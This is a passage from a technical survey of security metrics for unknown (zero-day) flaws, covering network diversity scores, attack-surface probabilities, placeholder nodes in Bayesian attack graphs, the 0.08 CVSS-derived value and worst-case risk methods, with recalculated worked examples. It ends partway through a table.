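| Web on A, web on B, ssh on C, web on D | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall, web on B, ssh on C, rsh on D | 4 | 4 |
| Firewall, web on B, ssh on C, web on D | 4 | 3 |

The fewest products on any path is two, which is also the network's k, and the fewest steps is three, so d2 is 2/3. Better use of diversity could raise k to 3, for example by replacing the web server program on either A or D alone. Replacing it only on B would leave k at 2, because the second path in the table does not pass through B.

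Wang, Zhang and colleagues reject using the lowest ratio of products to steps on a single path, which here is 2/4. Under that measure, a path with nine steps and three products would score 1/3, lower than a path with four steps and two products, even though it takes the attacker more effort. Finding d2 is NP-hard, like finding k. In simulations, a search that kept about four partial paths at each point came within roughly 3% of the true value.

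A network can have a high d2 and still be unsafe. If an attacker can reach the asset in one step, d2 is 1/1, the highest possible score, although k is only 1. The ratio shows how much diversity could still add to k, so an administrator needs to read it together with k. The same paper proposes a probabilistic measure, d3, to reflect all paths rather than only the easiest.

### Choosing products on a budget

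Replacing software costs money, so network owners must choose which replacements to buy. In *Diversifying Network Services under Cost Constraints for Better Resilience against Unknown Attacks*, Borbor, Wang and colleagues (2016) list the products that could provide each service and the cost of each switch. They then use a genetic algorithm to search for the choice of products that gives the highest k within the budget. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations.

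Their example network starts with a k of 1. Switching a web server from its present program to one of three alternatives costs 78, 12 or 34 units. With 78 units to spend, an administrator could buy the most expensive alternative for one server and raise k to 2. Using the two cheaper ones on two servers costs 46 units and raises k to 3. The best result also depends on restrictions other than the total:

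| Restriction, with a total budget of 124 | Spent | k reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 | 4 |
| A separate limit for each type of service | 90 | 3 |
| At most 100 on web servers and ssh together | 106 | 3 |
| Web spending at most 80% of ssh spending | 58 | 2 |

In simulations on larger networks, adding alternative products helped up to about 13 per service, but made little difference beyond that. The gain was smaller in networks where an outside attacker could reach more services directly. Borbor and colleagues assume that all products are equally likely to be exploited and that no two share a flaw. Because the search maximises only k, it can choose products that give the attacker more ways to succeed at the same k, which is how diversity did harm in the two-machine example.

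Li, Feng and Hankin (2018), in *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources*, drop the assumption that different products never share flaws. They measure the similarity of two products as the number of published flaws that affect both, divided by the number that affect either. Their method assigns products to make connected machines as dissimilar as possible, subject to rules such as "this host must run Windows". It does not use an attack graph, and it can process 10,000 machines in seconds to minutes.

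They tested it on a model of an industrial control network based on the spread of the Stuxnet worm. The attacker starts from an office computer with one zero-day exploit each for an operating system, a browser and a database. The diversity score is the attacker's chance of reaching the target if products shared no flaws and exploits could not be reused, divided by the chance when flaws are shared and exploits can be reused. The best assignment of software scored 0.81 and a nearly uniform one scored 0.07, so the attacker was about 12 times as likely to reach the target under the nearly uniform assignment. Fixing in advance which software four more machines had to run lowered the best score to 0.49, and also banning certain combinations of products lowered it to 0.48.

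Li and colleagues also simulated how long the attacker would take, with 1,000 runs for each starting point. Starting from one office computer, the attacker took an average of 45 time steps under the best assignment and 14 under the uniform one. The restrictions removed much of this advantage. When the attacker started from a supplier's network, the attack took about 15 steps under the two restricted assignments, slightly less than under the uniform one.

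Making neighbours dissimilar is also a different aim from raising k. Suppose two products with no flaws in common alternate along a row of ten machines. Each machine then differs as much as possible from its neighbours, but an attacker with one exploit for each product can compromise the whole row, so k is 2. Li and colleagues' method is better at containing a worm that carries few exploits, while Borbor and colleagues' search concentrates on the paths to a particular asset.

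### When some products are weaker than others

All the counts so far assume that flaws are equally likely in every product. In *Network Attack Surface* (2018), Zhang, Wang and colleagues try to relax this assumption without waiting for flaws to appear. A program's attack surface is the part that outsiders can access, including the functions that take in or send out data, the channels they use and the files they handle. A larger surface gives a flaw more places to occur.

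Their method sorts a program's exposed functions into groups according to the access an attacker needs and the privileges the attacker would gain. Each group gets a CVSS severity score, b. If group i contains s_i functions, the program's relative probability of having an exploitable unknown flaw is

p = 1 − ∏ (1 − p₀ × b_i / 10)^(s_i / n)

where n is the assumed number of functions per flaw and p₀ the assumed chance that an attacker finds it. With n = 30 and p₀ = 0.08, the mail server Courier scores 0.384 and its rival Cyrus 0.273. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody can know the true values of n and p₀, so the results serve only to compare programs.

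To score an attack path, they multiply the probabilities of its distinct products, and the network's worst-case score is the highest of any path. One path in their example goes through a firewall (0.48), the Courier mail server (0.384) and a firewall management tool (0.04), which gives about 0.0074. They can convert this score back into a count by calculating how many zero-days, each with a probability of 0.08, would together be equally unlikely. For this path the count is about 1.9 rather than 3, because the probabilities for the firewall and Courier are much higher than 0.08.

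Measuring an attack surface means analysing source code, which is slow for a program with millions of lines. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested ways of choosing which programs to analyse first. In their simulations, analysing 20% of the programs came within 5% of the result from analysing them all. That figure measures how closely the shortcut matches the full calculation, not how closely either matches the chance of a real attack.

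### Attacks that bypass network services

Wang and colleagues limit the k-zero-day model to attacks over network connections, so it only partly fits Stuxnet, which used four zero-days. The worm spread through shared folders, remote procedure calls and the print service, which the model would include as remote services. It also spread on USB drives, which need no connection. The analyst can represent an infected drive, or any other user mistake, only by giving the attacker a starting privilege, as for an insider.

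That assumption can affect k more than any change in the table of examples. In the rsh network, k is 4 for an attacker from outside. If an administrator plugs an infected drive into the administration computer, the attacker starts there and needs only a flaw in ssh to take the target, so k is 1. The count excludes any unknown flaw that the drive itself exploits. The model also cannot represent such a mistake as possible but unlikely, so the analyst must either assume it happens and report a k of 1, or leave it out and report a k of 4.

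## How do placeholder nodes bring unknown flaws into a probability estimate?

A placeholder node stands for an exploit of a flaw that the defenders have not identified, and someone has to assume a probability for each one. In the rsh network, an analyst can use a placeholder to represent the infected drive as possible but unlikely, instead of choosing between a k of 1 and a k of 4. Placeholders also let unknown and published flaws appear together in one Bayesian attack graph.

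Researchers have proposed two ways to represent unknown flaws. One adds a placeholder node to each condition that the attacker might gain. The other treats every network service as a possible zero-day exploit with its own pre-conditions. The two methods can give very different estimates even when the assumed probability is the same.

### A leak into every condition

Muñoz-González and colleagues sketch a way to add zero-days to their basic model by connecting each security condition to an extra node that has no parents. They suggest the same method for insiders and for attacks that trick employees.

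In a node that follows the OR rule, the extra node acts as what statisticians call a leak: a chance that the event happens through a cause missing from the model. The rule becomes

P(condition) = 1 − (1 − λ) × ∏ (1 − p_j)

where the product covers the listed steps open to the attacker, p_j is the chance that step j succeeds, and λ is the leak. If no listed step is open, the result is λ instead of zero. In a node that follows the AND rule, the probability is λ if any parent is false, and 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − ∏ p_j) if all are true. Muñoz-González and colleagues print formulas of this form, but for a different purpose. Their extra term is the error rate of an intrusion detector.

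In the FTP server example from the first section, a leak of 0.08 changes the table for root as follows.

| FTP step achieved | ssh step achieved | Without a leak | With a leak of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| yes | no | 0.65 | 0.678 |
| no | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.08 |

If the attacker is certain to try, adding the leak raises the total probability of root only from 0.866 to 0.876, because the two published flaws already make success likely. Once the administrator patches both flaws, only the leak remains, so the graph with the leak gives a probability of 0.08, while the ordinary graph gives 0.

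A leak also changes what an administrator can infer from an alarm. Poolsappasit and colleagues introduce their non-zero values when discussing this kind of inference. In their test network, an attacker needs root on the mail server to run a certain port scan, so evidence of the scan should make root access certain. If the scan could also happen through an unknown flaw, the alarm is weaker evidence of root access. Suppose root has a prior probability of 0.1, an attacker with root succeeds at the scan half the time, and the leak is 0.08. The probability of root after the alarm is then 0.43 rather than 1. A leak that is set too high can therefore make a real intrusion harder to trace.

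The larger difficulty is that a node without parents has no pre-conditions. Suppose an attacker must pass through three machines in a row, each with different software and no published flaws. If each step requires a zero-day with probability 0.08, the chance of reaching the third machine is 0.08³, or about 0.0005. If each machine has a parentless placeholder instead, the chance is 0.08, because the placeholder on the third machine works whether or not the attacker has taken the first two. The estimate is 156 times higher, and the firewalls and machines in between do not affect it.

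This behaviour suits attacks through a USB drive or by a dishonest employee, since neither needs a network path. It is wrong for a flaw in a network service, where the analyst should apply the leak only when the attacker controls a machine that can connect to the service.

The sketch also leaves unclear whether the analyst should create one extra node for the whole graph or a separate one for each condition. Sharing a node changes the estimate only if the uncertainty lies in the node itself rather than in the arrows leaving it. Suppose the asset is "root on the file server and root on the backup server", and neither server has a published flaw. With separate placeholders at 0.08, the attacker gains both with probability 0.0064. With one common node that is true with probability 0.08 and always opens both servers, the probability is 0.08. If the common node is always true and each arrow has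 a separate 0.08 chance, the probability is 0.0064 again.

Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, describe adding zero-days as adding one extra attack path for each condition, which fits separate placeholders better. They consider this easy to build but leave zero-days out because they see no way to estimate a reasonable probability. The only method they found in earlier work was to let the administrator choose the probability, which they think is hard for an administrator to do.

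Their paper also raises a problem of precision. It replaces exact calculation with loopy belief propagation, a faster approximation that can handle thousands of nodes with a root mean squared error below 0.03. An error of that size matters little for the database server in their example, which an attacker can compromise with probability 0.799. But it would exceed many estimates for paths made of zero-days, which are often 0.01 or less. The error might shrink when all the probabilities are small, but an analyst would need to check this before using the approximation.

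### Every service as a possible exploit

The other construction, which Wang and colleagues call a resource graph, comes from the 2014 paper on network diversity that introduced d1 and d2. Like the k-zero-day model, it gives every remotely accessible service and firewall a hypothetical exploit with pre-conditions, so the attacker still has to reach a service before attacking it.

The analyst then fills in four sets of probabilities:

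1. the chance that an exploit succeeds when all its pre-conditions hold;
2. zero, if any pre-condition is missing;
3. one, for gaining a condition after any exploit that yields it has succeeded;
4. the chance that an exploit succeeds when the attacker has already used another exploit of the same product.

The fourth set represents reuse. An attacker who has broken one copy of a web server has the code and skill to break another, so this probability should be higher than the first.

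Their worked example uses the network of machines A to D from the previous section, in which A, B and D run the same web server and the attacker wants to control D.

The firewall, ssh and rsh steps and the web server on A each have a probability of 0.08, the paper's value for a zero-day. The same web server on B and D gets 0.5, which would suit a published flaw with a mid-range CVSS score. Wang and colleagues describe all the values in the example as arbitrary and do not explain why the same program has two. Modelling reuse raises the 0.5 to 0.9 where the attacker has already used the web server exploit.

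| Machine | Probability without reuse | Probability with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.007 | 0.0103 |

Without reuse, the attacker can take B from A or through the firewall, each with probability 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. The chance that at least one of these works is then 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078.

Both routes to C depend on A, so the calculation treats success and failure at A separately. If the attacker takes A, B also falls with probability 0.52, and the attacker can try ssh on C from A alone or from both machines, which gives a 0.118 chance of taking C. If the attacker fails at A, they can reach C only through the firewall and B, with probability 0.0032. The total is 0.08 × 0.118 + 0.92 × 0.0032, or 0.0124. On D, either rsh or the web server is enough, so the attacker succeeds from C with probability 1 − 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.54. Multiplying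 0.0124 by 0.54 gives 0.0067, which the paper rounds to 0.007.

The figure with reuse is harder to reproduce. If any earlier use of the web server exploit raises the later chance to 0.9, the probability of reaching D is 0.0133, not the printed 0.0103. The calculation gives 0.0103 if the web server attack on D can succeed only after the attacker has used the exploit on both A and B. But under that rule, an attacker who compromised C directly from A could not attack the web server on D, which cannot be the intention.

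The example also treats attacks on ssh from A and from B as independent, although both target the same program on the same machine. An attacker who has no working ssh exploit while on A will not acquire one by moving to B. If a single 0.08 probability covers both attempts, the probability of reaching D without reusing the web server exploit falls from 0.0067 to 0.0050.

### One node for each exploit the attacker might hold

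A Bayesian network can't contain loops, so an arrow that represents reuse has to run from an earlier attack to a later one. In the example, the attacks on the web servers on A and B have no fixed order, because the attacker may take A first, or may break the firewall and take B first. A single arrow between the two attacks would cover only one of these orders, and adding the reverse arrow would create a loop.

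The remedy is to add one parent node for each product, representing "this attacker can exploit this product", and connect it to every copy of the product. The node's probability is the chance that the attacker has an exploit, and each arrow's probability is the chance that the exploit works on a particular machine. The two-machine example in the previous section, in which diversity nearly doubled the risk, has this structure. The same group later rebuilt its diversity measure around such nodes.

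If the web server and ssh each get a shared node at 0.08, with a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt, and the firewall and rsh stay at 0.08, the attacker reaches D with probability 0.0052. This is half the printed figure with reuse, mostly because the two ssh attacks now depend on the same exploit.

Shared placeholders make the calculation slower. An analyst can fold a placeholder that affects only one condition into that condition's probability table, as in the leak formula, without making the problem larger. A shared placeholder links distant parts of the graph, and exact methods such as the junction tree algorithm have to account for that link. But without the shared placeholder, the model treats unknown flaws in ten copies of the same program as independent.

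### From a probability to a diversity score

The measure d3 compares the attacker's chances with and without reuse:

d3 = P(asset, no reuse) / P(asset, with reuse)

In the example, Wang and colleagues calculate d3 as 0.007 / 0.0103, or about 0.68. They interpret d3 as the probability that an attacker who can compromise the asset could still do so if every copy of a product were different. A score of 1 would mean further diversity could not help.

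With the recalculated figures, 0.0067 and 0.0133, d3 is about 0.50. The unexplained values of 0.5 for the web server affect d3 much more. If every first use of an exploit has a probability of 0.08 and every later use 0.9, the attacker reaches D with probability 0.0011 without reuse and 0.0111 with it, and d3 is 0.10. The same network, which had seemed moderately diverse, now appears to be one where reuse makes the attacker ten times as likely to succeed. When a first attempt is already likely to succeed, reuse can add little, so the printed example understates what diversity could achieve.

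For some networks, d3 also cannot be interpreted as a probability. In the two-machine example, d3 would be 0.1536 / 0.0792, or 1.94, which exceeds 1. The definition assumes that making products different never helps the attacker.

### From a probability back to k

To compare d3 with their other measures, Wang and colleagues convert each probability into an equivalent number of zero-days:

equivalent number = log p / log 0.08

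The attack-surface measure in the previous section uses the same conversion. A probability of 0.08 counts as one zero-day, and 0.0064 as two. In the example, 0.007 is equivalent to 1.96 zero-days and 0.0103 to 1.81, so reuse lowers the measure by 0.15 of a zero-day. With shared nodes, 0.0052 is equivalent to 2.08, close to the network's k of 2.

Unlike k, the equivalent number also depends on how many paths share the minimum. In the first section's toy network, assume the attacker has an independent 0.08 chance of having an exploit for each product, and exploits always work.

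| | k | Probability of reaching host 2 | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Policy 2 | 2 | 0.0177 | 1.60 |

Restricting ssh to listed addresses raises k by one, but the added protection is equivalent to only 0.6 of a zero-day because the attacker can combine a flaw in ssh with a flaw in any of three other products.

The conversion still requires a good probability estimate. If the chance for each product is 0.3 and the analyst also uses 0.3 in the logarithm, Policy 2 is equivalent to 1.35 zero-days instead of 1.60. A higher probability makes the attacker more likely to hold at least one of the three alternatives, so the second requirement offers less protection. The result is the same for any probability only when there is a single path through distinct products.

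### Where 0.08 comes from

Wang and colleagues derive the probability of 0.08 from CVSS, the scoring system for published flaws. They describe a zero-day as a flaw with an "unavailable" remedy, an "unconfirmed" report and the maximum base score. They report that these settings give a score of 0.8 out of 10, which they convert to 0.08. They do not show the calculation, and the settings do not produce that score.

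Version 2 of CVSS, which Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky explain in *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, has three groups of metrics. The base group covers the flaw's lasting features. The temporal group covers features that change, including remedies and reports, and adjusts the base score:

temporal score = base score × exploitability × remediation level × report confidence

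An unavailable remedy has a multiplier of 1.00, so it leaves the score unchanged. An unconfirmed report has a multiplier of 0.90. Exploitability here means the state of exploit code, and its multiplier runs from 0.85 for an unproven exploit to 1.00 for one that works everywhere. With the maximum base score of 10 and exploitability left undefined, which also counts as 1.00, the result is

10 × 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 9.0

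Dividing the score by ten gives a probability of 0.9, more than 11 times the paper's value. An unproven exploit would lower the score only to about 7.7. The lowest temporal multipliers, which include one for an official patch, reduce a base score of 10 only to 6.7, so no temporal settings can bring it down to 0.8.

In version 2, 0.8 is the lowest base score above zero. The formula gives it to a flaw that does partial harm to only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that an attacker can use only from the machine itself, under difficult conditions and after logging in more than once. The match may be a coincidence, but 0.8 corresponds to the mildest flaw the system can describe, whereas the paper links it to a flaw with the maximum base score.

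The temporal settings also describe a zero-day poorly. NIST's *CVSS Tutorial* defines an unconfirmed flaw as one with a single unconfirmed source or several conflicting reports, but a zero-day known only to an attacker has no public report. CVSS lowers the score of a poorly documented flaw because defenders have less reason to believe it exists, yet the lack of documentation helps an attacker.

### Is 0.08 conservative?

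Wang and colleagues call their value conservative because it uses the maximum base score. In security, a conservative estimate errs towards too much risk. But they note that the lowest CVSS score in the national database at the time was 1.7, which would convert to 0.17. Their value for an unknown flaw is less than half that.

Poolsappasit and colleagues calculate the probability by doubling the product of three component ratings, which leads to a similar comparison. With the version 2 ratings, their conversion gives every published flaw a probability of at least 0.12. A flaw that is easy to exploit over the network without logging in gets a probability of almost exactly 1.

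A lower number is defensible because a score for a published flaw assumes that the flaw exists and that attackers can learn about it, whereas a placeholder must also account for whether a flaw exists, whether someone has found it and whether the attacker has it. A possession probability of 0.08 may therefore be sensible, or even too high for a weak attacker. But this argument does not draw on CVSS, and records of real zero-days, which a later section examines, are a better source for the value.

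Whether a low value is cautious also depends on what the analyst is estimating. On a path through three copies of the same program, with a 0.9 chance of reusing the exploit each time, a value of 0.08 gives a 0.0648 chance of compromise and a d3 of 0.008. A value of 0.3 gives a 0.243 chance of compromise and a d3 of 0.11. The lower value makes the network look less diverse but also less likely to be compromised, so an analyst who chooses 0.08 to get a cautious d3 could underestimate the chance of a breach.

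The value also lacks a time period. If 0.08 is the chance that an attacker gains an exploit in a given year, and the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or 0.34. If 0.08 is the chance for a single attempted intrusion, the five-year chance depends on how often the attacker tries and whether later attempts use anything new.

### How much the answer depends on the set-up

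Adding detail to a graph can raise or lower the estimated risk. Suppose a machine runs five programs, and a flaw in any of them would give an outside attacker control. If each placeholder has a probability of 0.08, an analyst who adds one for the whole machine gets 0.08, and an analyst who adds one for each program gets 0.34. With 20 programs, the second figure would be 0.81. The higher estimate may be right, since more exposed programs give an attacker more opportunities. But if 0.08 was meant to cover the whole machine, the extra placeholders count the same risk several times. Splitting an attack into two necessary steps lowers the estimate, because the added step multiplies it by another 0.08.

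The table gives the chance of compromise for a path through three machines. The reuse probability is 0.9 throughout, and the last row uses the leak construction.

| Construction | Zero-day probability 0.08 | Zero-day probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three different products | 0.0005 | 0.027 |
| Two machines share a product | 0.0058 | 0.081 |
| All three share a product | 0.0648 | 0.243 |
| Parentless placeholder on the last machine | 0.08 | 0.3 |

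With three different products, raising the value from 0.08 to 0.3 increases the attacker's chance of success about 53 times, from roughly 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 37, because the value is cubed. If all three machines share a product, the chance rises only 3.75 times. The estimate is therefore least reliable for networks with many different products in sequence, which are the ones that look safest. At 0.9, the value that follows from the paper's own CVSS settings, the chance of getting through three different products would be 0.73.

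The choice of construction can matter more than the choice of value. At a value of 0.08, replacing three different products with three copies of one product raises the estimated probability by a factor of about 127. An administrator can at least check which software the machines run, but has no similar way to check the value of 0.08.

Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that absolute values matter less when administrators use the probabilities only to rank threats. This is true if every route contains the same number of zero-days, since changing the probability assigned to each zero-day then affects all routes equally. If the numbers differ, the ranking can change. For example, suppose an administrator can close only one of two routes to an asset. The first requires one zero-day and a published flaw that the attacker can exploit with probability 0.2. The second requires two different zero-days.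 If each zero-day is assigned a probability of 0.08, the routes succeed with probabilities of 0.016 and 0.0064, so the administrator should close the first. If the assigned value is 0.3, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.09, so the administrator should close the second.

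## What can be calculated when the placeholder probability is not known?

An analyst who cannot justify a probability for a placeholder can still calculate how high it could be before the risk became unacceptable. The analyst can also start from a rough guess and find the highest risk that any probability within a set distance of that guess would produce, or assume that the attacker has a given exploit and work out the consequences.

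### Solving for the breaking point

If a placeholder has no parents, the risk to the asset changes in a straight line as the placeholder's probability changes. Let x be that probability, P₀ the risk if the attacker lacks the exploit and P₁ the risk if the attacker has it. Then

risk = (1 − x) × P₀ + x × P₁

and if L is the highest risk the defender will accept, x can rise to

x* = (L − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

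before the risk passes the limit. The analyst runs the graph twice, once for P₀ and once for P₁, and needs no estimate of x. If x* is 0.6, the defender has to judge only whether the true value could be above 0.6.

Li and Hankin (2017), in *Effective defence against zero-day exploits using Bayesian networks*, apply this idea to industrial control systems and call the breaking point the system's tolerance. The unknown value is the zero-day's exploitability, the chance that an attacker who tries it succeeds. Each node is a whole machine, and at each step the attacker picks one weakness of the next machine. The analyst can therefore add a zero-day to a machine without knowing the zero-day's pre-conditions.

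In a small example, an attacker breaks into a workstation and then into a controller that runs physical equipment. The risk is the chance that the plant fails its control requirement, and the two machines contribute equally to it. The accepted limit is 27%. An exploitability of 34% is enough for a zero-day on the workstation to push the risk above this limit, and 10% is enough for one on the controller.

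Li and Hankin's larger study has four machines: an operator's display, a workstation and two field controllers. Known weaknesses have exploitabilities of 60% to 80%, which they convert from published ratings such as "easy to exploit". Monitoring counts for 30% of the safety requirement and control for 70%. The risk is 30.94% without a zero-day. Adding a zero-day with an exploitability of 80% raises the risk to 34.23% if it is on the display, or 34.6% if it is on the workstation.

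Li and Hankin then add defences that each halve the exploitability of the known weaknesses they cover. With a limit of 30%, one defence raises the workstation's tolerance from 31% to 74%. (Li's *How we can secure critical infrastructure against zero-day hacks* gives 72% for the same result.) The position of a defence matters more than the number of defences. Covering a weakness that the display and the workstation share, close to where the attacker enters, reduces the risk more than three other defences combined.

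### An attacker who chooses at random

The risk without any zero-day is 30.94%, already above the 30% limit, so the starting tolerance of 31% doesn't make sense as a breaking point. Adding a workstation zero-day with an exploitability below 31% would bring the system back within the limit. Similarly, adding a zero-day on the display lowers the risk unless its exploitability is above 49%.

Li and Hankin noticed that a weak zero-day could lower the risk. They attribute this to their assumption that attackers choose uniformly among the available weaknesses and the option of doing nothing. One of the display's two known weaknesses has an exploitability of 0.8. If the other has 0.7, the average over the three options is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 3, or 0.5. A zero-day adds a fourth option, which the attacker chooses a quarter of the time, so it lowers the average if its exploitability is below 0.5, which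 is close to the reported 49%.

The table shows the chance of losing the display under this assumption and under two others.

| Exploitability of the zero-day | Attacker picks at random | Attacker picks the best | Attacker tries everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zero-day | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

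If the attacker always picks the best weakness, an extra option never lowers their chance of success, so the odd result disappears and the risk is higher throughout. If the attacker chooses at random, even a zero-day that always works gives them only a 0.63 chance of success, because they usually try something else. Some of the study's results of "full tolerance", where the risk stays within the limit even if the exploit is certain to work, may be due more to the assumption of random choice than to the defences.

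*Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) makes the opposite assumption. It defines an organisation's risk as the success probability of the attacker's best path, because an attacker who can see the defences will choose that path. Under this definition, Li and Hankin's main claim, that defending known weaknesses raises the tolerance to unknown ones, holds only in part. Suppose the attacker takes the workstation through a known weakness with probability 0.8 and then needs a zero-day on the controller. If the risk limit is 0.2, the tolerance for the zero-day is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Halving the known weakness's probability to 0.4 doubles the tolerance to 0.5. But if the zero-day is on the workstation itself and is more likely to succeed than the known weakness there, the attacker uses the zero-day, and defending the known weakness has no benefit.

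Li and Hankin test one zero-day at a time and leave more intelligent attackers and combinations of zero-days to later work. A tolerance for one machine therefore assumes that the network has no other unknown flaws.

### The worst case near a guess

Another approach uses a guessed probability but treats it as unreliable. *Towards Reliability/Security Risk Metrics for Large-Scale Networked Infrastructures* (Marbukh, 2022) provides the base model. Each exploit has a yes-or-no variable for whether it would succeed once its pre-conditions hold, and a loss function assigns a loss to each combination of these variables' values. In the worked example, eight exploits with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 lead to a database server, and the expected loss is 8.7% of the server's value.

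*Towards Security Metrics Combining Risks of Known and Zero-day Attacks* (2023) extends this to zero-days. The analyst first averages the loss over the published exploits, whose likelihoods can be estimated, and then takes the highest expected loss over all zero-day likelihoods within a set distance of their assumed values.

The 2023 abstract describes the limit only as a "controlled deviation", but Marbukh's other work points to relative entropy as the distance. Marbukh lists a cyber version of entropic value-at-risk among the possible extensions of the 2022 model, and the follow-up, *From Exploit Prediction in the Wild to System-Specific Cyber Security Risk Metrics*, cites the article that introduced that measure. As *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) defines it, entropic value-at-risk is the worst expected value over all distributions whose relative entropy from a baseline stays within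 a limit. For an attack graph, this gives

worst-case risk = max over Q of E_Q[loss], subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) × ln( Q(s) / P(s) )

where s runs over the combinations of zero-days the attacker might have, P is the assumed distribution, Q is an alternative and ρ is the distance allowed. For one placeholder that moves from p to q, the distance is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

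In Marbukh's example, every path ends with the same exploit, which has a probability of 0.1. Suppose this exploit is a zero-day and the other seven are published. Averaging over those seven gives a loss of 0.871 if the attacker has the zero-day and zero otherwise. A distance of 0.1 lets the zero-day's probability rise from 0.1 to 0.257, so the worst-case loss is 0.224, compared with 0.087 at the original probability.

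When there are two paths, the method can change the decision about which to close. The previous section compared closing a mixed route, which needs one zero-day and a published flaw with a 0.2 chance of success, with closing a double route, which needs two different zero-days. Closing the mixed route was better when every zero-day had a probability of 0.08. The table gives the worst-case risk from the route left open.

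| Distance allowed (ρ) | Mixed route open | Double route open, exploits independent | Double route open, exploits linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.196 |
| 1.0 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.321 |

The risk from the mixed route can't exceed 0.2, because the published flaw still has to work, but the double route has no such limit. If the attacker's exploits remain independent, the advice changes to closing the double route at a distance of a little over 0.3.

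In the last column, the worst case can also make the two zero-days more likely to occur together, as they would be for an attacker who holds several exploits. The advice then changes at a distance of only 0.02. Entropic value-at-risk allows this correlation because it searches over every distribution. The 2023 abstract describes a worst-case Bayesian attack graph in which the exploit likelihoods vary, which is closer to the independent version. An analyst needs to decide which version applies before using the method, because at a distance of 0.1 they lead to different advice about which route to close.

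The guessed base value still has a large influence. At a distance of 0.1, a base value of 0.01 can rise to 0.08, a base value of 0.08 to 0.23, and a base value of 0.3 to 0.51. A placeholder with a base value of zero stays at zero however large the distance. There is also no natural choice of distance. *From Exploit Prediction in the Wild* proposes using public data on exploits to set a range for the risk, and the defender's private records of past attacks to choose a point within it. This could work for published flaws, but few defenders have enough records of zero-day attacks on their own network to do the same for unknown ones.

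### Regret instead of the worst case

Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. Zhang and Malacaria compare two alternatives for handling uncertainty about how well defences work, but the same arithmetic can be used for zero-days. The first, minmax regret, calculates how far each plan's risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk in each scenario, then selects the plan whose largest excess is smallest. The second selects the plan with the lowest product of risks across the scenarios.

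Take the two routes again, with one scenario in which zero-days have a probability of 0.08 and another in which they have 0.3.

| Plan | Risk at 0.08 | Risk at 0.3 | Largest regret (ratio) | Largest regret (difference) | Product of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the mixed route | 0.0064 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.030 | 0.00058 |
| Close the double route | 0.016 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.0096 | 0.00096 |

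Closing the double route is better if the defender judges by the worst case, since 0.06 is less than 0.09, or by regret measured as a difference. Closing the mixed route is better if the defender uses the product or measures regret as a ratio. Zhang and Malacaria allow either form of regret, and in their simulations the product rule gave the lowest average risk across scenarios. For a defender whose asset is very valuable, the difference seems the better guide, because a ratio of 2.5 between two small risks matters less than three extra percentage points of risk.

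### Assuming the attacker has the exploit

Conditioning requires neither a guessed probability nor the distance for the exploit under test. The analyst sets one placeholder's probability to 1, recalculates the graph, and repeats this for every placeholder and then for every pair. This resembles MulVAL's search for hypothetical bugs, but the result is a probability instead of a yes or no.

In the toy network under Policy 2, if each product has one placeholder and exploits always work, the attacker needs a vulnerability in ssh and another in any one of the web server, iptables and the firewall.

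| Exploits the attacker certainly has | Chance of reaching host 2, others at 0.08 | Chance with the others at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0 |
| Web server, iptables or firewall (any one) | 0.08 | 0 |
| ssh | 0.221 | 0 |
| Two of web server, iptables and firewall | 0.08 | 0 |
| ssh and any one other | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives k. No single exploit is enough to compromise the asset, but three of the six pairs are, so k is 2. In general, k is the size of the smallest set of placeholders that lets an attacker compromise the asset when the analyst sets all other placeholders to zero and treats published flaws as certain to work. This is true only if all copies of a product share one placeholder.

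The middle column, unlike k, shows how much each exploit helps the attacker. An ssh exploit raises the attacker's chance of success about twelvefold, and any other exploit raises it four- or fivefold, so ssh is the program to isolate first. These figures depend on the probability of 0.08 assumed for the remaining placeholders.

The analyst should also condition on a placeholder that means the attacker has an exploit, not that the exploit has worked on a given machine. Assuming that someone has exploited ssh on host 2 means also assuming that the attacker found a way through the firewall or host 1, which is part of what the analyst wants to test.

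Conditioning also connects k with the robust metric. Making a placeholder with a base value of 0.08 certain takes a distance of ln(1/0.08), or 2.53. When exploits are independent, making the loss of host 2 certain takes a distance of 2.53 under Policy 1 and 5.05 under Policy 2. Dividing these by 2.53 gives 1 and 2, the values of k for the two policies. If the worst case allows dependence between exploits, the distance under Policy 2 falls to 4.03, because the attacker can combine the ssh exploit with any of three others. Dividing 4.03 by 2.53 gives 1.60, the equivalent number of zero-days from the previous section.

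### Conditioning on a simulated plant

Baiardi and Sammartino (2026), in *Quantifying Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems to Zero-Day Threats*, applied conditioning to a model of an industrial plant with 54 machines and 138 permitted connections. They gave one machine at a time a zero-day that almost always works, and simulated an attacker trying to reach the controllers. At each step, the attacker took the available move with the highest product of success probability and value. The last column of the table shows x*, calculated from their results with an accepted risk of 10%.

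| Machine with the zero-day | Intrusions that succeed | Mean time to succeed | x* for a 10% limit |
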